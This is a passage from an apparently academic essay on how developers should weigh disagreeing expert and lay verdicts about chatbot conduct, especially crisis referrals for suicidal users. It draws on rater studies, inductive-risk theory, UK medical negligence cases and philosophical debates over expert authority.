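The psychiatrist study included neither step. Its researchers inferred a conflict of values from the interviews and from the consistent direction of the differences, with A scoring higher than C in 52% of comparisons and lower in only 15%. That consistency rules out random slips, but raters who understand a scale differently will also differ consistently. Even the dispute over disclaimers is partly factual. A reminder that the chatbot is only an AI might make a lonely user less dependent on it or drive the user away, and a trial could show which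 happens more often.

### Verdicts that nobody gave

Developers often handle disagreement by averaging the scores. This works well for random mistakes, since errors in opposite directions cancel out. But when experts apply different standards, the average can be a score that none of them would agree with.

Suppose a reply has no disclaimer but suggests seeing a therapist, and A gives it 4 for boundaries while C gives it 2. The average is 3, which in the rubric describes a reply that has a partial disclaimer, such as "I'm not a doctor", but is still a little too directive. Neither psychiatrist thought the reply had such a disclaimer. A model trained on thousands of these averages would learn a standard for disclaimers that nobody had proposed. A compromise between A and C might still be the best policy, but someone should have to argue for it.

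Majority voting can go wrong in a similar way if the developer counts votes on each question separately. Suppose three clinicians agree that the chatbot in Case B did harm if and only if the user was in serious danger and another referral would have helped. Ana thinks both were true, so she calls the conduct harmful. Ben thinks the danger was serious but another referral wouldn't have helped, and Cora thinks another referral would have helped but the danger was slight, so both call the conduct harmless. Two of the three believe that the danger was serious, and two believe that another referral would have helped. A developer that combines those two majorities will conclude that the chatbot did harm, although two of its three clinicians say it didn't. Legal theorists call this the doctrinal paradox, and it can also happen in courts with several judges.

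### Choosing between rival experts

The user in Case B may still want to know which of two clinicians to believe. A novice can't directly judge which expert understands the subject better, but in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed five kinds of evidence a novice could use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, signs of interest or bias, and track records.

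**Arguments.** A novice may be unable to check an expert's premises but can notice when one expert answers the other's objections and the other has no reply. Goldman warned that judging experts this way can reward those who are merely good at debating. Still, the user could ask the clinician who wants more referrals what happens to people who leave the chat when pressed. Arguments should help lay people more with AI conduct than with particle physics, because they can follow more of them. For example, anyone can consider C's point that a chatbot doesn't know how isolated its user is.

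Agreement among more experts adds evidence only if they have thought for themselves. In Goldman's example, a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, so their agreement adds nothing. Three Spring Health clinicians who learned the same rubric together are much more independent than that, but their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three clinicians who didn't know each other. Agreement between people with different outlooks is stronger evidence. Psychiatrists A, B and C disagreed about a lot but still gave the replies fairly high average safety scores, which is a good reason to believe that most of those replies weren't very dangerous.

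**Credentials.** These can expose a fraud but don't help anyone choose between A, B and C, who are all certified psychiatrists.

**Interests and biases.** A clinician has a financial reason to find a chatbot safe if their employer sells it, or dangerous if they expect to lose work to it. Existing opinions can also bias experts. The psychiatrist study acknowledges that its raters' views on using AI for mental health support partly shaped their scores.

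Goldman thought experts' track records might be a novice's best evidence about whom to trust. Someone who can't follow an astronomer's calculations can still check whether an eclipse happens on the predicted day. People who judge AI conduct seldom have a record like that. A clinician who calls a transcript dangerous rarely learns what happened to the user, and developers replace their models so often that a reviewer's experience with one may be of little use in judging the next.

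Disagreements between security engineers are easier to settle. If two of them disagree about whether an agent's new login setting lets outsiders into a system, someone can try to get in. After a few dozen such tests, a novice would know which engineer to trust. Chatbots are new, but the pediatrician in Case A can draw on a long medical record of what happens to infants who drink the wrong things.

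Clinicians who review emotional support could build a track record by attaching a forecast to each verdict, for example that the user won't contact a crisis line in the next week. With the users' consent, the developer could follow up on some cases and publish how often each reviewer's forecasts were right. The user in Case B could then use these results, which are better evidence than a license, to decide which clinician to believe about the risks.

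## Professional values and the people affected

A clinician with an excellent forecasting record could still reach a verdict that the user in Case B rejects. A forecast gives only the chance of harm. To call the conversation harmful, the clinician must also decide how large a chance is too large. That depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be, which isn't a purely clinical question, and the user may answer it differently.

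### The cost of each mistake

Philosophers of science use the term "inductive risk" for the chance of being wrong when you accept or reject a hypothesis. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, credits the term to Carl Hempel. No evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so every rule for accepting hypotheses risks accepting a false one or rejecting a true one. Whoever sets the rule has to decide how bad each error would be. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that this gives values a role in science generally.

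Values play an indirect role. Hoping that a chemical is safe is not evidence that it is, but the consequences of a mistake affect how much evidence to demand. Douglas discusses experiments on whether dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, cause cancer in laboratory animals. Researchers who set a strict standard for statistical significance raise fewer false alarms but miss more real effects, and a lax standard does the opposite. Only a better experiment, such as one with more animals, can reduce both kinds of error.

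Verdicts of harm involve the same choice. Let *p* be the probability that an action did harm, *F* the cost of a false alarm (calling a harmless action harmful) and *M* the cost of a miss (calling a harmful action harmless). Suppose that correct verdicts cost nothing. Then the expected cost of calling the action harmful is (1 − p) × F, and the expected cost of calling it harmless is p × M. The first is lower when

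p > F / (F + M)

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. Suppose the clinician and the user in Case B both think there is a 20% chance that dropping the referral did harm. The clinician considers a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm, which gives a threshold of 1/10 (10%), so the clinician calls the conversation harmful. The user considers a miss only twice as bad, which gives a threshold of 1/3 (about 33%), so the user calls it harmless.

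If 20 of 100 such conversations did harm, a judge who calls them all harmful raises 80 false alarms, and one who calls them all harmless makes 20 misses. The clinician considers those misses as bad as 180 false alarms, while the user considers them only as bad as 40. The clinician therefore calls the conversations harmful and the user calls them harmless, though neither has made a mistake in reasoning. A developer who sees only the two verdicts may think that the user has underestimated the danger, and defer to the clinician on a question of fact about which the two agree.

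Sometimes the instructions to reviewers set the threshold for calling an answer unsafe. Draelos and her coauthors counted any answer that could harm a patient as unsafe. Read literally, that definition puts the threshold close to zero.

Douglas reports a possible solution from Richard Jeffrey and Ernan McMullin, who thought that scientists could leave weighing the consequences of error to the people who apply their results. The clinician would then report only "20%". A developer could easily try this by asking reviewers for a probability as well as a verdict, which would also show roughly where each reviewer's threshold lies.

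Douglas objects first that people treat a scientist's word as authoritative and act on it, so scientists share responsibility for the foreseeable results of being wrong. The second objection is that scientists also take risks long before they announce a conclusion, when they choose a method, classify their data and interpret them, and the people who use the results never see most of those choices. This objection is more serious for verdicts on AI, because a reviewer who reports only a probability has still had to decide what to count.

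In the chatbot audit by Nepal and colleagues, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored highest on the main measure, persistence in recommending outside help. But once the scripted user had changed the subject, it asked about the user's safety in only 0.7% of its replies, compared with 90.7% for GPT-5.6 Luna. The four Claude models rarely repeated the referral but asked about safety in nearly every reply while the user was refusing help. Someone who wanted to be looked after without being sent elsewhere might rank these chatbots very differently. Nepal and colleagues published both sets of figures and explained that their criteria came from clinical guidelines and gatekeeper training, but a reader who saw only the persistence scores could easily mistake a professional priority for a neutral measurement.

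### Why a profession may lean one way

Members of a profession work under common pressures that can push many of them in the same direction. A developer who consults several clinicians therefore can't assume that their leanings will cancel out, as they would tend to if the clinicians' thresholds varied at random.

Liability is one thing that can lower a clinician's threshold for calling a conversation harmful. A clinician who fails to act before a suicide may face a lawsuit, while one who makes an unnecessary referral rarely will. Suppose a clinician thinks a miss is four times as bad for the user as a false alarm, which gives a threshold of 20%. If fear of a lawsuit makes the miss feel nine times as bad, the threshold drops to 10%. The clinician would then label a conversation with a 15% chance of harm harmful instead of harmless, even though the risk to the user is the same. A clinician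 who only scores transcripts isn't treating anyone and may not face this legal risk, but habits from the clinic probably carry over.

Clinicians also learn from the patients who reach them. Nepal and colleagues note that most people who see a crisis line's details while searching online about suicide don't call, and that many who leave emergency care after a suicidal crisis don't attend follow-up appointments. So clinicians seldom meet people who talked to a chatbot through one bad night, felt better and told nobody, and they don't meet those who told nobody and died. These gaps could make their probability estimates too high or too low.

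A survey published by Varadarajan and colleagues in November 2026 gives some idea of who is missing. It covered 202 American adults who had used AI for emotional support and had had mental health problems in the past year. AI was the only support that 16.3% of them used, and 70% of that group had had suicidal thoughts within the year.

Some clinicians have a duty to break a patient's confidence and report when they believe a life is in danger. Clinicians may see this as protection, but it may give patients a reason to keep quiet. In the survey, 21.3% said they had turned to AI partly because they feared what might happen if they told a professional. One participant cared for a husband with Alzheimer's disease and, if admitted to hospital, would have had nobody to watch him. A clinician who counts a false alarm as only a wasted phone call overlooks the harm it could do to the husband. The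 chatbots in the audit urged users to seek outside help in 8,818 replies, but asked what was stopping them in only 173 (2%) of those replies.

Who enters and stays in the profession may matter too. People who believe in treatment are presumably more likely to train as clinicians, and those who lose that belief are more likely to leave. This is a guess, and such selection can't explain everything, because the three psychiatrists who scored 360 replies had very different clinical outlooks.

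Some of what looks like bias in experts is knowledge. A clinician who has sat with bereaved families may weigh a missed danger heavily because they have seen the harm it does. But they have probably spent much less time with people harmed by a false alarm.

### What people at risk would want

Varadarajan and colleagues also asked their participants how a chatbot should respond to someone who says they are thinking about killing themselves and partly want to do it. Just over half of the participants had experienced suicidal thoughts in the past year, and 71.3% were in therapy or taking psychiatric medication.

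They ranked six possible responses. Three continued the conversation or adapted it to the person, and three were referrals, which gave crisis resources or handed the person over to a human. The researchers subtracted the average rank of the referrals from the average rank of the other three responses. A score of +3 would mean that someone ranked all three referrals at the top, and −3 that they ranked them all at the bottom.

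| Participants | Average preference for referral or handoff |
|---|---|
| No suicidal thoughts in the past year | +1.30 |
| Any suicidal thoughts in the past year | +0.54 |
| Two or more markers of risk | +0.07 |

The people most likely to receive a referral were therefore the least keen on it. If the trend extends to people with no mental health problems, a developer that polls the general public about Case B will find that most lay judges side with the clinician. The poll would look like public backing for more referrals, but the people being referred would be much less enthusiastic.

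A score of +0.07 is close to indifference, though, not a rejection of referrals. The most popular response overall was to acknowledge what the person had said and then show standard crisis resources. Among participants to whom a chatbot had suggested professional or crisis support, 97.9% thought chatbots should do so. The user in Case B probably wouldn't have objected to the first crisis number. The clinician wants a second or third one after a refusal, which the survey didn't cover.

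The sharpest split was over connecting the person to a human immediately, which 44 people (21.8%) ranked first and 50 (24.8%) ranked last. Any fixed rule on handoff would give a large group the response it wanted least.

A clinician could read the same survey differently. Participants with suicidal thoughts reported about as much benefit from AI as the others, but more harm and more reliance on it. Varadarajan and colleagues asked whether a chatbot had ever encouraged or normalized harmful behavior, discouraged the person from talking to others, or reinforced an ungrounded belief. At least one of these had happened to 44.1% of participants without active suicidal thoughts and 66.7% of those with them, and to 19 of the 21 who had spent time in a psychiatric hospital that year. Perhaps a chatbot has taught some people not to want a handoff. The survey can't show whether this is so, because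 it collected all its answers at one time and relied on memory. People in worse distress may also steer their conversations toward darker subjects, or remember them more negatively.

The clinician could add that people answering a survey about an imagined disclosure may not know what would keep them safe in a real one, and Varadarajan and colleagues accept this. A survey also can't reach people who have died by suicide, for whom a miss was worst.

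But the survey offers little support for the clinician's remedy either. Participants whose chatbots had suggested professional help were not detectably more likely to contact a professional afterward (odds ratio 1.09, 95% confidence interval 0.66 to 1.86), though the result doesn't rule out a worthwhile benefit. Those whose chatbots had suggested contacting a friend, relative or peer were more likely to contact someone they trusted (odds ratio 2.00, interval 1.34 to 3.49), but this doesn't show that the suggestion was the cause.

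The rankings are best treated as evidence about how bad a false alarm would be for the person. Someone who ranks immediate handoff last is reporting that an unwanted handoff would be bad for them, and they are in a good position to know. The rankings are much weaker evidence about how likely a person is to come to harm without a handoff.

### Four cases in medical law

Courts have long had to decide how much of a verdict to leave to a profession, because a judge hearing a negligence claim against a doctor usually has no medical training. English courts at first left almost all of the verdict in such cases to doctors, but they now decide part of it themselves.

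**Bolam (1957).** John Bolam suffered fractures during electroconvulsive therapy, in which doctors pass a current through the brain to treat mental illness. The staff had not held him down or warned him of the risk. MDDUS, an organization that defends doctors against negligence claims, reports in *A responsible body of medical men* that the psychiatrists who testified disagreed on both points. One called the lack of restraint "foolhardy" and said he always warned his patients. Another thought the full details might drive a patient away.

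The judge told the jury that where special skill was involved, the standard was "not the test of the man on the Clapham omnibus", meaning the ordinary reasonable person. MDDUS's *Not the man on the Clapham omnibus* recounts that a doctor was not negligent if a responsible body of doctors skilled in the field accepted the practice as proper. The jury found for the hospital. This rule let doctors decide both the technical question of restraint and what to tell patients about their own risks.

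**Bolitho (1997).** Patrick Bolitho, aged two, was in hospital with breathing trouble. Nurses called a senior doctor twice, but she didn't come, and Patrick later suffered a cardiac arrest and brain damage. She said she wouldn't have put a tube into his airway even if she had come, so the claim depended on whether leaving him without one would have been acceptable. Five experts testified that any competent doctor would have inserted the tube, and three disagreed. The trial judge had doubts about the three but didn't feel entitled to replace expert views with his own, and the family lost.

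The House of Lords, then the highest court, upheld the result but added that a court may reject a body of expert opinion that has no logical support, though it will very seldom be right to do so. *The Bolam Test Lives On* (1998), a comment in a law journal, argues that this does not go far enough. It argues that if the trial judge had preferred the five experts, he would still have been relying on medical opinion, and that judges in other kinds of case routinely choose between expert witnesses.

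That complaint is persuasive where the experts disagree about facts, and here they did disagree about whether the boy's symptoms pointed to respiratory failure. But inserting the tube meant anesthetizing and ventilating a small child, which is itself dangerous, so the doctors also had to set a threshold for doing it. An earlier case, *Hucks v Cole*, shows when a court can safely overrule a profession on where to set the threshold. A doctor had not given penicillin to a patient whose infected skin could have led to blood poisoning, and distinguished colleagues said they would have done the same. The court still found negligence, because the danger was grave and the precaution was cheap and easy. People without medical training can see that when *F* is tiny and *M* is enormous, the threshold is very low on any sensible set of values.

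**Montgomery (2015).** Nadine Montgomery, who was small and diabetic, was expecting a large baby. Her doctor didn't mention a 9–10% risk that the baby's shoulders would get stuck, because she expected Montgomery to ask for a cesarean if told, and thought cesareans were not in mothers' interests. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and the complications left him severely disabled. The case was Scottish, but the ruling also changed the law in England.

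In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court accepted that identifying a treatment's risks takes medical expertise, but held that this expertise doesn't extend to deciding which risks a patient should hear about. A doctor must disclose a risk if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to consider it significant, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. Doctors may withhold information that would damage the patient's health, but this exception can't become the general rule.

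The UK Supreme Court's reasoning comes close to the argument from inductive risk. It quoted a judge in an earlier case about a 1% chance that chickenpox in pregnancy would cause serious damage to the baby. A doctor and the mother could agree on that figure, yet the doctor might consider the chance insubstantial while the mother might find it large enough to want to decide for herself. The court also warned that if professional practice determined what doctors had to disclose, courts would approve differences in disclosure that came from how much respect doctors felt they owed their patients rather than from medical science.

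**McCulloch (2023).** Neil McCulloch went into hospital twice with chest pains and died of a cardiac arrest the day after his second discharge. His cardiologist didn't mention anti-inflammatory drugs because he wasn't in pain when she saw him and hadn't been clearly diagnosed with the heart inflammation the drugs might have treated. Some doctors would have prescribed them, and others supported her decision. His family's lawyers argued that a judgment of "clinical suitability" includes a value judgment the patient may disagree with, and that a court should therefore decide which alternatives a patient hears about.

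In *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the UK Supreme Court held that a doctor must explain the treatments they consider reasonable for a patient, but needn't mention others if a responsible body of medical opinion supports that judgment. For example, if responsible doctors support ten treatments for a condition but the patient's doctor, with such backing, considers only four reasonable, the doctor must explain all four but not the other six. The court feared that a wider duty would force doctors to tell patients about treatments they thought inappropriate, make decisions harder for patients and encourage defensive medicine.

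| Case | What the profession decides | What it doesn't decide |
|---|---|---|
| Bolam | The standard of care, including what to tell the patient | Very little, if a responsible body of doctors supports the conduct |
| Bolitho | The standard for diagnosis and treatment | Whether its own reasoning is logical |
| Montgomery | Which risks exist and how large they are | Which risks matter enough to disclose |
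| McCulloch | Which alternative treatments are reasonable | Which of the reasonable ones the patient chooses |

These cases concern whether doctors met their duties to patients, and a chatbot isn't a doctor, but each test suggests a way to divide up a verdict on an AI action. Case A is easy under every test because no responsible body of physicians would recommend salty broth for a newborn.

In Case B, the chatbot would be at fault under a rule like Bolam's only if no responsible group of clinicians would have dropped the subject after one refusal. Clinicians disagree enough that the chatbot might well meet this standard, so deferring to professional opinion could clear a chatbot that many professionals object to. Bolitho's condition would at least require the chatbot's defenders to explain why one refusal was enough.

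Under a rule like Montgomery's, clinicians would estimate the danger, but the chatbot would have to tell the user whatever someone in their position would want to know. That might include what happens on a crisis call and whether police could be sent. The chatbot in Case B would do badly by this standard because it gave a crisis line number without explanation. Neither the clinician nor the grateful user had raised this problem.

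McCulloch's limit matters because somebody has to decide whether continuing to talk without outside help is a reasonable option. If that is a clinical judgment, the clinician can win the argument by leaving the user's preferred option off the list. The family's objection therefore seems stronger for Case B than it was for McCulloch, because his cardiologist's reasons were mostly medical, whereas a clinician in Case B may exclude an option because of how they weigh privacy against safety. An adult of sound mind can still refuse any treatment that a doctor recommends, but clinicians will often decide whether a person in a suicidal crisis is of sound mind.

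### Lived experience as knowledge

The user in Case B might claim to have knowledge that the clinician lacks, as well as different values. The best-known example of such knowledge comes from sheep farmers in Cumbria, in northwest England, whom the sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed. In 1986, rain carried radioactive cesium from the Chernobyl accident onto the hills there, and the government restricted the sale of sheep from the area. Government scientists expected the restrictions to last about three weeks because they relied on what was known about clay soils, which hold on to cesium. In Cumbria's acid, peaty soils, the grass kept taking up cesium, and the restrictions lasted for years.

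The scientists also tested whether spreading a clay mineral on the ground would help, using sheep fenced into plots. The farmers warned that hill sheep do badly when penned in, and the scientists eventually abandoned the experiment for that reason.

The scientists needed these facts, which the farmers had learned by keeping sheep on those hills. But no farmer could tell how much cesium a sheep contained by looking at it. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans later argued that the farmers were experts without certificates. If so, the example supports listening to people with relevant experience much more than it supports listening to people who merely have something at stake.

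Someone who has been through several suicidal crises may know how it feels to get a third referral from a chatbot at two in the morning, or what made them close the chat. These are facts about the effects of the chatbot's action, and the clinician needs them to estimate both the danger and the harm of a false alarm.

Experience can also reveal harms that a developer's categories omit. In *Just a strange pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025), 637 people of varied age, gender and ethnicity judged whether AI-generated images were biased, sexually explicit or violent, and left 5,372 comments. Many comments described something else, such as fear at a distorted face. Fear came up 233 times, most often about violent images and second most often about images that annotators had marked as not harmful.

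However, the annotators tended to rate the images as more harmful to others than to themselves. One guessed that Africans might take offense at a picture that showed only Black people. That may be a good guess, but the annotator wasn't describing their own experience. Wang and colleagues reasonably treat such comments as moral reasoning that a developer should read. They didn't check whether the images had hurt anyone, and a diverse panel of raters is not the same as a panel of affected people.

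Even a firsthand report has limits. The user in Case B knows how the conversation felt but can't know from experience what a different referral would have done. They also can't speak for everyone in their position, since 44 people ranked immediate handoff first and 50 ranked it last. Vivid experiences can also mislead. Someone whom the police once took to a psychiatric ward may overestimate how often a crisis call ends that way, just as an emergency physician may overestimate how often a suicidal crisis ends in death. Counting how many calls lead to a police visit and following people who never reached a hospital would help correct these mistakes.

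## From knowing better to having the final say

Suppose a panel of clinicians has none of these blind spots. Its members have counted the police visits, followed the people who never reached a hospital, and learned from former patients how a third referral feels, and their forecasts are excellent. They read the transcript in Case B and conclude that the chatbot should have pressed harder. The user, who never chose them, disagrees. The charge of technocracy is that the panel has no right to settle the matter, even if its judgment is better than the user's. More accurate forecasts can't answer this charge, because it is about the panel's authority.

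### The expert/boss fallacy

The best-known version of the charge comes from an exchange between the philosopher David Estlund and the economist Bryan Caplan. Caplan thought voters were systematically wrong about economics and wanted economists to have more say over policy. In *Expert/Boss Fallacy*, Estlund (2006) wrote, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He compared Caplan's position to arguing, "I'm right about what the law should be. Therefore I should rule," where the second sentence doesn't follow from the first.

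The argument needs another premise, perhaps that whoever knows best may make laws and force others to obey them. Estlund points out that, under this premise, if Catholics happened to be right about what the law should be, they would be entitled to rule everyone else, including people with sensible reasons for doubting Catholic doctrine. The premise is no more plausible when applied to economists or clinicians.

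Even in medicine, a doctor's right to make decisions about a patient's body comes mainly from the patient's consent, according to Estlund (2009) in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*. The doctor's expertise is a good reason to consent, but it doesn't replace consent. The user in Case B agreed to talk to a chatbot, but never agreed to let clinicians decide how the conversation should go.

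Estlund's premise is that expertise justifies authority only if people with a wide range of views could accept the claim to expertise. Those views can be mistaken, but not crazy or vicious. In *Why Not Epistocracy*, Estlund applies this to John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes. ("Epistocracy" means rule by those who know best.) Estlund grants that education helps people govern wisely. But if the people who sought education were also more racist, their racism might cancel the benefit. This demographic objection, as Estlund calls it, requires only that a reasonable citizen could suspect such a flaw. A user could similarly object that clinicians' training helps them recognize danger, but their fear of lawsuits may make them too quick to call a conversation harmful.

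Accuracy still matters on this view. A coin toss is fair, but nobody thinks it could justify sending someone to prison. Estlund's model is a jury trial. A jailer must not release a convicted prisoner even if the jailer believes the prisoner is innocent, and the neighbors must not punish someone the jury has acquitted. The verdict binds them even if it is wrong, because reasonable people can accept the procedure and it is more accurate than chance. A body that judged AI actions could therefore have authority without being the most accurate judge available.

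### Whether the test defeats democracy too

Caplan replied that "because I know best" is a more satisfactory answer than "because there are more of us." In *The Circularity of General Acceptability*, Caplan also suspected that Estlund's test was circular. If popular views count as reasonable because they are popular, the test will always favor majorities. If popularity doesn't make a view reasonable, a majority's views might be too unreasonable to count, and Caplan asked how wrong a majority could be and still rule. Estlund leaves largely open which views count as reasonable, so the test can't be used to answer that question.

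In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, Jason Brennan (2011) tries to avoid the fallacy by reversing the argument. He claims only that incompetent people shouldn't be in charge, not that experts should be. He imagines a jury that ignored the evidence, another that relied on bizarre conspiracy theories, and a third that convicted a man for being a Muslim. He argues that the defendants would have no duty to accept these verdicts, even if the juries happened to be right or had judged all their other cases well. Brennan concludes that people may not force a high-stakes decision on others if they made it incompetently or for morally unreasonable reasons, and he would restrict the right to vote accordingly.

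Crowd workers who glance at a transcript for ten seconds are like the first jury, and Brennan's principle would be a good reason to ignore their ratings when the stakes are high. It would also disqualify a clinician who skimmed the transcript. But someone still has to judge, and if a developer disqualifies every lay judge, the experts decide and the user can again ask who made them boss. Brennan accepts that reasonable people could object to any test of competence, but he defends restricted voting as the lesser injustice.

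In *On the Compatibility of Epistocracy and Public Reason*, Mulligan (2015) argues that the demographic objection also applies to democracy. Caplan's research suggests that voters underestimate the benefits of dealing with foreigners, and several studies found that racism cost Barack Obama a significant number of votes in 2008. A reasonable person could suspect that such biases outweigh any wisdom the crowd has. Democracy would then fail Estlund's test too, and Mulligan argues that an objection that applies to every plausible form of government can't be a sound objection to any one of them.

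In his defense, Estlund argues that democracy needs less justification than epistocracy because unequal voting rights put some people permanently under others, while a citizen who is outvoted today may win tomorrow. Mulligan replies that if all political power needs justifying, the natural starting point is no government at all. Quong (2010), in *The distribution of authority*, also denies that epistocracy involves more authority than democracy in a way that would make it harder to justify.

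Expertise needn't create a ruling class, either. Lippert-Rasmussen (2012), in *Estlund on Epistocracy*, suggests that judges' votes could count for more on criminal justice and teachers' votes for more on education. This arrangement suits verdicts on AI. Pediatricians could judge the broth and security engineers the login settings, with neither group having special say in the other's field.

Yet Lippert-Rasmussen agrees with Estlund that knowing better doesn't always justify authority, and offers a more practical reason. People may resist a decision that experts impose but carry out one they helped make, so the second can do more good even if it is slightly worse. Some participants in the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues had turned to AI partly because they were afraid to tell a professional. If clinicians made chatbots respond the way professionals do, some of these people might stop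 confiding in chatbots too. That is speculation, but a developer could test it before adopting the clinicians' rule.

These criticisms weaken Estlund's test more than the charge of fallacy. The test probably can't show that lay majorities should prevail, because a reasonable person could object to them too. But the critics don't show that being right is enough to put someone in charge.

### Following an expert you can't identify

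In *Authority and Expertise*, Viehoff (2016) rejects rule by experts without relying on what reasonable people could accept. On this account, an expert has authority over you only if obeying the expert makes up for your own unreliability. It can't do this if you are as bad at finding the expert as you are at answering the original question.

Suppose a user judges conversations like Case B correctly 60% of the time. A real expert is right 80% of the time, and a convincing fraud 20%. If the user picks the real expert with probability *q* and then obeys, the chance of a correct verdict is

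0.8*q* + 0.2(1 − *q*)

This is higher than 60% only if *q* is more than two thirds. A user who picks the expert less often than that would do better to judge alone.

A government claims to rule nearly everyone in its territory, so political authority also requires that most citizens be able to identify the same expert. For practical skills this is often possible. People who can't make shoes can tell whether a pair fits, and patients with different ideas about medicine can agree that one doctor cures more people than another. Viehoff also imagines a plane passenger who has to help someone having a heart attack. If a doctor on board gives instructions, the passenger ought to follow them. It is already clear that the passenger should help, so the doctor needs no special insight into that question. Likewise, the parent in Case A already wants the baby to live and can easily find out who is a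 physician, so the physician's instruction not to give the broth has authority.

People find it harder to agree on a moral expert, because they can check a moral expert's record only against their own considered opinions. The user in Case B will think most highly of people who take privacy seriously, and the clinician of people who put survival first. Each may find someone with better judgment than their own, but probably not the same person. They might agree on signs that don't depend on their moral views, such as a lack of bias, but those signs are too common to single anyone out.

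People could still converge if they all followed some conspicuous marker without asking what it stood for, much as children obey their parents. Viehoff doubts this would work for long in politics. Power and its rewards would attract people who had the marker but not the expertise, and followers who didn't know the marker's purpose couldn't tell when it had stopped working. A "clinically reviewed" badge on a chatbot could lose its value in the same way.

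All this concerns the duty to obey someone *because* they are an expert. Viehoff allows that expertise can also be a good reason to appoint someone to an office whose authority has another basis. If people already follow whoever holds the office, they are better off if that person is reliable, even if they can't judge this themselves. Landa and Pevnick (2019) argue that well-designed representative democracies already select particularly competent people to govern.

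Users therefore don't need to know which pediatricians are best if the developer can find out for them. But the developer also needs a right to decide, which the pediatricians' expertise doesn't give it. In *Political Authority and Expertise*, Peter argues that political authority should rest partly on mutual accountability, because political decisions are so complex that people often have valid grounds to contest claims to expertise. The same could be said of a panel that decides how chatbots should treat people in a crisis.

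### Authority that comes from an office

Viehoff separates a duty to obey from a reason to appoint. Dowding (2023), in *Ethical Expertise and Moral Authority*, makes a related distinction about ethics. An engineer has "content authority" over whether a bridge is safe because people have good reason to believe the engineer and can check the claim against evidence. People have reason to follow the decisions of someone with "governance authority" because they need somebody to decide, even if they aren't sure that this person knows better than they do. Dowding argues that ethics committees have only governance authority.

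A hospital or university ethics committee can stop a study, but it gets that power from the law and the institution's rules. People can usually appeal its decisions, and it doesn't have to include a professional ethicist. Government ethics commissions have less power because they only advise, and the government remains responsible for the decision. The British body that advises on animal experiments must have eight doctors or vets and at least one lawyer among its 12 members. The law doesn't require the body to include a philosopher, though it usually has one.

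Dowding also disputes an example that David Enoch uses to defend moral deference. Whenever a war breaks out, Enoch at first thinks it is justified, while his colleague Alon condemns it. Within weeks Enoch comes to agree with Alon. When the next war starts, Enoch should apparently defer to Alon at once. Dowding agrees but explains the deference differently. Enoch's only evidence that Alon was right is Enoch's own later judgment. Enoch is trusting Alon to keep a cool head, which doesn't require superior knowledge of morality.

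The user in Case B may need calm judgment. Suppose most people who had been in the same position said a month later that they wished the chatbot had pressed harder. Their considered judgment would support the clinician and give the user a reason to defer that didn't depend on accepting the clinician's values. Nobody could ask the people who had died, and the survivors might disagree. But the survivors' answers would be better evidence of whose judgment to trust than another professional qualification would.

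Dowding's account explains how a committee can bind people who doubt its wisdom. Competence still matters, since Dowding accepts that an authority will lose its standing if it stops working to people's advantage. An AI review panel would also need an institution behind it with the right to decide. If that institution is the developer, the panel has only as much authority as the developer can give it.

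### Lawmakers who take moral advice

Lawmakers who consult ethicists about a subject such as embryo research face a similar problem. If they defer, a few unelected people gain more influence over a moral question than other citizens have. Peter Singer defends such advice by arguing that elected leaders are free to reject it. That is a good answer if the leaders can assess the ethicists' argument. If the argument is too complex for them, they must either trust the conclusion or ignore someone they believe is more likely to be right, so their freedom to reject the advice is a weaker safeguard than it seems.

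Even if ethicists only explained what follows from values that the lawmakers already hold, those values often wouldn't settle the question. Norway's biotechnology act calls for respect for human dignity and personal integrity, but those principles alone don't determine which prenatal tests to allow. Similarly, *Claude's Constitution* tells the model to respect people's choices and to take signs of danger seriously, but an ethicist who applied it to Case B would still have to decide how many refusals are enough, which is what the user and the clinician disagree about.

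A more promising answer is that lawmakers should justify their decisions with reasons that citizens can understand. They couldn't justify a law with a moral argument they can't follow, so they have no need to defer to one. They may miss some correct but difficult advice. They can still defer to engineers about the chance that a bridge will collapse, as long as they decide for themselves how much risk a shorter commute is worth. A developer could adopt a similar rule and act on an ethicist's verdict only when it can explain the moral reasons to its users in plain words.

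Lay judgments don't automatically solve the problem of legitimacy either. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* (Schuster and Kilov, 2025) examines crowdsourced moral judgments, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and constitutional AI, which trains a model on written principles. It argues that none of them gives people who reasonably disagree a good reason to accept a system's answer to a controversial moral question, either as likely to be correct or as politically legitimate. Replacing the crowd with ethicists wouldn't by itself give them such a reason.

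### Three uses of a verdict

Political rulers claim final authority over everyone in their territory and enforce it with violence or the threat of it. An expert verdict on one AI action can have much weaker effects, so how seriously to take the charge of technocracy depends on what people do with the verdict.

**Informing people.** Physicians rated chatbot answers for Draelos and colleagues, but nobody had to act on the ratings. Similarly, if a clinician publishes a critical review of the conversation in Case B, the user can read it and carry on as before. Estlund's question hardly arises because nobody has bossed the user around. The clinician still has a duty to be careful, but experts need no special authority to state an opinion.

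**Retraining the system.** If the developer uses the clinician's verdict as training data, the chatbot may start repeating referrals to millions of people who have never heard of the clinician. This is closer to ruling, though it still isn't coercion, because a user who dislikes the new behavior can try another chatbot. The 17 that Nepal and colleagues tested differed widely in how long they persisted. Users would lose that choice if every developer adopted the same clinical standard, and switching doesn't help people who are affected by the system but don't use it.

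Leaving the chatbot unchanged also affects millions of people, including those who would have welcomed a second referral and won't get one. If the developer had to find a policy that no reasonable person could object to, it could neither retrain the chatbot nor leave it alone. Mulligan raises the same difficulty about government. The charge of technocracy therefore isn't a reason to rule out all retraining on expert verdicts.

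The objection has very little force against a correction about broth, because every parent wants the baby to live and hardly anyone could reasonably deny that pediatricians know more about newborns. It is much stronger against a rule about refusals, which would apply one profession's balance of privacy and safety to everyone. The developer needs to be able to justify its authority to set such a rule with more than the claim that its clinicians know best.

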